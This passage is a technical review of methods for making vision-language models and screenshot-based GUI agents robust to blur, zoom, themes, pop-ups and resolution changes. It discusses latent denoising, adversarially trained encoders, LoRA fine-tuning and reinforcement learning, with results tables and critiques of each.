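Doubts that robustness transfers automatically go back to research on image classifiers. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one type of distortion outperformed people on that type but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not protect a network against uniform noise, even though both cover the picture in random specks.

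Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offered an explanation for why some later methods seemed to do better. In *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, they used a neural network's internal representations to measure how closely the altered training images resembled the corrupted test images. Augmentation helped most when some of the training images came close to the test corruption. They then built a new set of corruptions, chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, and several popular augmentation methods did noticeably worse on it. Methods such as AugMix may therefore do well on ImageNet-C partly because their training images resemble its corruptions.

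For agents, this suggests that a training set needs some dark screens, but they need not be the majority. It also suggests that ordinary image augmentation will do little to prepare agents for changes in zoom. Random blurs and color shifts can make a page look a bit like it has an unfamiliar theme, but they don't rearrange it as zooming can.

In the ICML version of their work, Saxena and colleagues call for training that emphasizes resampling and geometric changes, because those caused the largest losses. By Mintun and colleagues' reasoning, such training should make models better at handling shrunken screenshots. It is less clear whether it would also help with a page that the browser has redrawn.

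### Training a model to repair its own visual tokens

Latent denoising, the method that Parikh and colleagues propose, avoids choosing image filters for training. It damages the visual tokens inside the model instead, just before they reach the language model. During training, the method mixes random noise into about 10% of these tokens:

$$\tilde{z}_i = (1 - \tau_i)\, z_i + \tau_i\, \epsilon_i$$

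Here $z_i$ is the clean token, $\epsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise, and $\tau_i$ is a random strength between 0 and 0.15. The method replaces another 2% of the tokens with a blank placeholder. The noise falls mainly on the parts of the picture that the encoder treats as important, and the blanks mainly on the rest.

A small extra network is then trained to reconstruct the encoder's clean features from a middle layer of the language model. Penalizing its errors pushes the language model to keep an accurate internal record of the picture. After training, the developer removes the extra network and stops adding noise, so the finished model runs at the same speed as before.

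The training uses no blurred or noisy pictures, so any improvement on them would be the kind of transfer that Geirhos and colleagues failed to find. Parikh and colleagues report improvements on all 11 benchmarks under all four families of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital). The tests that require reading matter most for a screenshot agent. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores before and after the training, with blur at severity 5. The drops are differences between the published scores.

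| Benchmark | Clean, before | Clean, after | Blurred, before | Blurred, after | Drop, before | Drop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (photographs) | 60.2 | 64.6 | 51.1 | 57.9 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| TextVQA | 81.8 | 83.7 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 47.9 | 47.8 |
| OCRBench | 82.3 | 84.2 | 19.9 | 22.3 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| ChartQA | 83.0 | 85.4 | 22.7 | 24.6 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

On the photographs in GQA, the model scored higher and blur lowered its score by less. On the three reading tests, it improved by about 2 points whether or not the image was blurred, so the drop from blur hardly changed. Across all four families of corruption, the drop on these three tests shrank by an average of only 0.4 points. LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better, and its drops under blur shrank by about 1 point.

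So latent denoising made Qwen2.5-VL somewhat better at reading but no more robust. This fits the method, because blur degrades the image before it reaches the encoder, and the training only teaches the language model to make better use of the encoder's output.

Dark mode removes no information, so by the same reasoning this kind of training could help more with dark mode than with blur. Parikh and colleagues did not test theme changes.

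### Robust encoders and small print

Another approach is to replace the vision encoder with one that is hard to fool. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA-1.5 with adversarially trained encoders. In adversarial training, a program repeatedly finds the tiny pixel changes that would most mislead the network, and the network learns to answer correctly despite them. The changes here were at most 4 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, too faint for most people to notice.

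Such training teaches an encoder to ignore small differences between pixels, which may make it worse at reading small print. Malik and colleagues tested each model on 500 images per benchmark, including TextVQA and OK-VQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | OK-VQA, clean | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 56.3% | 42.9% | 6.2% |
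| FARE | On ImageNet, kept close to CLIP | 52.4% | 31.0% | 15.5% |
| Sim-CLIP | On ImageNet, kept close to CLIP | 53.0% | 24.9% | 13.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | On ImageNet only | 45.0% | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| AdvXL-H | On web images with captions, then ImageNet | 51.2% | 21.0% | 14.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | On web images with captions | 53.8% | 39.0% | 29.5% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | On web images with captions | 54.9% | 42.3% | 32.1% |

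Most of the robust encoders lost much of their ability to read. With Sim-CLIP, the model kept 94% of its accuracy on general questions but only 58% on questions about text, so a developer who tested only general questions would have missed the loss in reading ability.

AdvXLCLIP-H avoided this loss, though. It came within about three questions in 500 of ordinary CLIP on clean text and did five times as well under attack. It is a larger encoder than CLIP, which may have helped. AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as CLIP, scored about 4 points lower, a difference that chance could produce with 500 images.

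AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H share the same pretraining, but AdvXL-H had a further round of adversarial training on ImageNet, and its clean TextVQA score is half as high. ImageNet's labels name objects, so an encoder can do well on it without preserving any letters. The subject matter of the training seems to have mattered more for reading than the attacks did. In most interfaces, text differs from its background by 100 levels or more, so an encoder can be insensitive to a change of 4 levels and still distinguish the letters easily.

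None of this tests dark mode, zoom or even blur. Resisting images that an attacker has tuned against a model may not help with a screen in an unfamiliar theme, which is a very different problem. These encoders are also unsuitable for screens as they stand. CLIP and its closest relatives here take images of 336×336 pixels, and shrinking a full HD screen to that width would leave 16-pixel text less than 3 pixels tall.

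Malik and colleagues also found that adversarial training can backfire. It cut a LLaVA model with the ordinary CLIP encoder from 54.5% to 36.5% average accuracy on clean questions, and the model still failed completely under the strongest attacks. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, clean accuracy fell only from 51.9% to 49.4%, and accuracy under those attacks rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. They conclude that adversarial training works only if the model already has robust visual features. A developer who trains an agent with a fragile encoder on difficult screens could run into the same problem.

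### Fine-tuning on zoomed pages

Wang and colleagues tried the most direct remedy for the zoom weakness by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B further on altered web pages. They then repeated the GUI-Perturbed tests on different pages.

They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small correction to it. For a table of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the corrected table is

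$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be. With $r = 8$, a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights needs only 64,000 new numbers instead of 16 million. In total, Wang and colleagues trained 0.042% of the model's parameters.

One training set contained only restyled pages, another contained only pages at 70% zoom or with smaller text, and a third contained all of these. A larger set contained 24,935 screenshots, and a comparison set contained 25,000 ordinary samples from five public datasets. The accuracies in the table are averages over direct and relational instructions.

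| Training data | Accuracy, unchanged pages | Drop at 70% zoom, direct | Drop at 70% zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500 restyled | 63.1% | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 6,500 zoomed out or with smaller text | 63.1% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 6,500 of all kinds | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 24,935 of all kinds, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 24,935 of all kinds, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
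| 25,000 ordinary samples | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The drop stayed between 5.4 and 6.0 points whatever the model was trained on, even when the training data included pages at exactly the test's zoom level. These differences are too small to be meaningful, because Wang and colleagues measured the untrained model's drop on direct instructions twice and got 6.2 points the first time and 5.6 the second.

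The paper describes the outcome as a loss of performance, which is accurate for some of the results. After three passes over the larger set, accuracy on zoomed pages with direct instructions fell from 85.3% to 77.2% in one configuration, and accuracy on desktop screenshots in ScreenSpot-v2 fell by about 6 points. But average accuracy on unchanged pages fell by only 0.2 points for each of the smaller sets, so it would be more accurate to say that training on those had almost no effect.

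The small adapter limits what the experiment can show, because it may not have been able to change how the model reads a page. The larger set was also a weak test of zoom training, because five of its eight versions of each page are restyled and only about 3,100 of its screenshots were at 70% zoom.

The training objective may also contribute to the weakness. It rewards the model for writing the recorded coordinates and gives no extra credit for a click that lands elsewhere inside the right button. Wang and colleagues point out that it never directly teaches the model where elements are relative to each other. They claim only that this standard recipe doesn't fix the weakness, and leave open whether other training could.

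The result bears on whether zooming out hurts because models remember positions or because the targets get smaller. Training on zoomed pages should correct remembered positions, but it doesn't make the targets any larger. An unchanged drop in performance therefore favors target size as the explanation, provided the training was strong enough to teach the model anything, which isn't certain.

GTA1-7B is a version of UI-TARS with added reinforcement learning on clicks. On relational instructions, it hit nearly twice as many targets as UI-TARS. Zooming out to 70% lowered its score by more points, but it remained far ahead and kept a slightly larger share of its hits. As with the models in AgentHijack, it was better in every condition but not much more tolerant of the change.

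### Reinforcement learning on disturbed screens

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning on whole desktop tasks and disturbed the screen during training. They also started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

The model attempts each task four times, and an attempt earns 1 point if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with a penalty for output in the wrong format. The method then compares each attempt with the others:

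$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. If one attempt succeeds and three fail, the success gets a value of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. If all four attempts fail, comparing them gives no information, so the method substitutes an earlier success at the same task if it has one.

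This much is standard, but the method also runs each attempt with a randomly chosen visual disturbance, such as a pop-up or a shrunken screenshot. An attempt may succeed only because its disturbance was easier, and the method would still treat its actions as better.

The finished system also includes an "onlooker", a second copy of the trained model that describes what changed after each step and checks for problems before the task starts. These are the results for the full system:

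| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Full system | Gain in points | Retention, before | Retention, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 24.21% | 27.80% | 3.59 | | |
| Pop-ups | 10.28% | 21.51% | 11.23 | 42% | 77% |
| Login request | 10.48% | 20.15% | 9.67 | 43% | 72% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.31% | 27.28% | 3.97 | 96% | 98% |
| Overlapping apps | 19.25% | 21.17% | 1.92 | 80% | 76% |
| Lost network connection | 22.02% | 23.09% | 1.07 | 91% | 83% |
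| Resolution change | 11.69% | 12.53% | 0.84 | 48% | 45% |

The large gain on pop-ups shows that an agent can learn to cope with a disturbance. The gain held up when Sun and colleagues changed the wording of the pop-ups, so the agent had not merely memorized one message. However, these pop-ups are drawn onto the screenshot and don't exist on the computer. An agent can succeed by ignoring them, whereas a real cookie banner may block the page until someone closes it.

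The gain on login requests probably has little to do with vision. The onlooker reports the locked screen and asks for a restart, and the agent then works in the repaired environment.

Of these disturbances, the resolution change is closest to what screenshot agents routinely encounter, and the system barely improved on it. The gain of 0.84 points is about three tasks out of 369, and retention fell slightly. Sun and colleagues shrink the finished screenshot from 1920×1080 to 960×540, which corrupts the image rather than re-rendering the interface at a lower resolution. If neither the harness nor the model converts the click coordinates back to the original scale, better vision won't help, and adding a line of code to the harness to convert them would help more than more training.

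It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the training. Removing either the reinforcement learning or the onlooker lowered the scores, so both contributed. Sun and colleagues also took their 128 training tasks from the benchmark they used for testing. The gain on undisturbed tasks is about 13 tasks, and the agent might have learned some of those individually.

Both training experiments used UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model from 2025. Its developers did not publish its full training recipe and apparently published no test of how well it handles different themes. A larger model might have more capacity to learn these changes, or might already handle them without extra training. A more informative experiment would train all of a newer model's parameters on pages that the browser has redrawn at many zoom levels and in many themes, then test it on tasks, zoom levels and themes that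 were not in the training data. Testing on a new theme matters most, because otherwise the experiment could not distinguish a model that can handle dark mode in general from one that has learned only three particular dark palettes.
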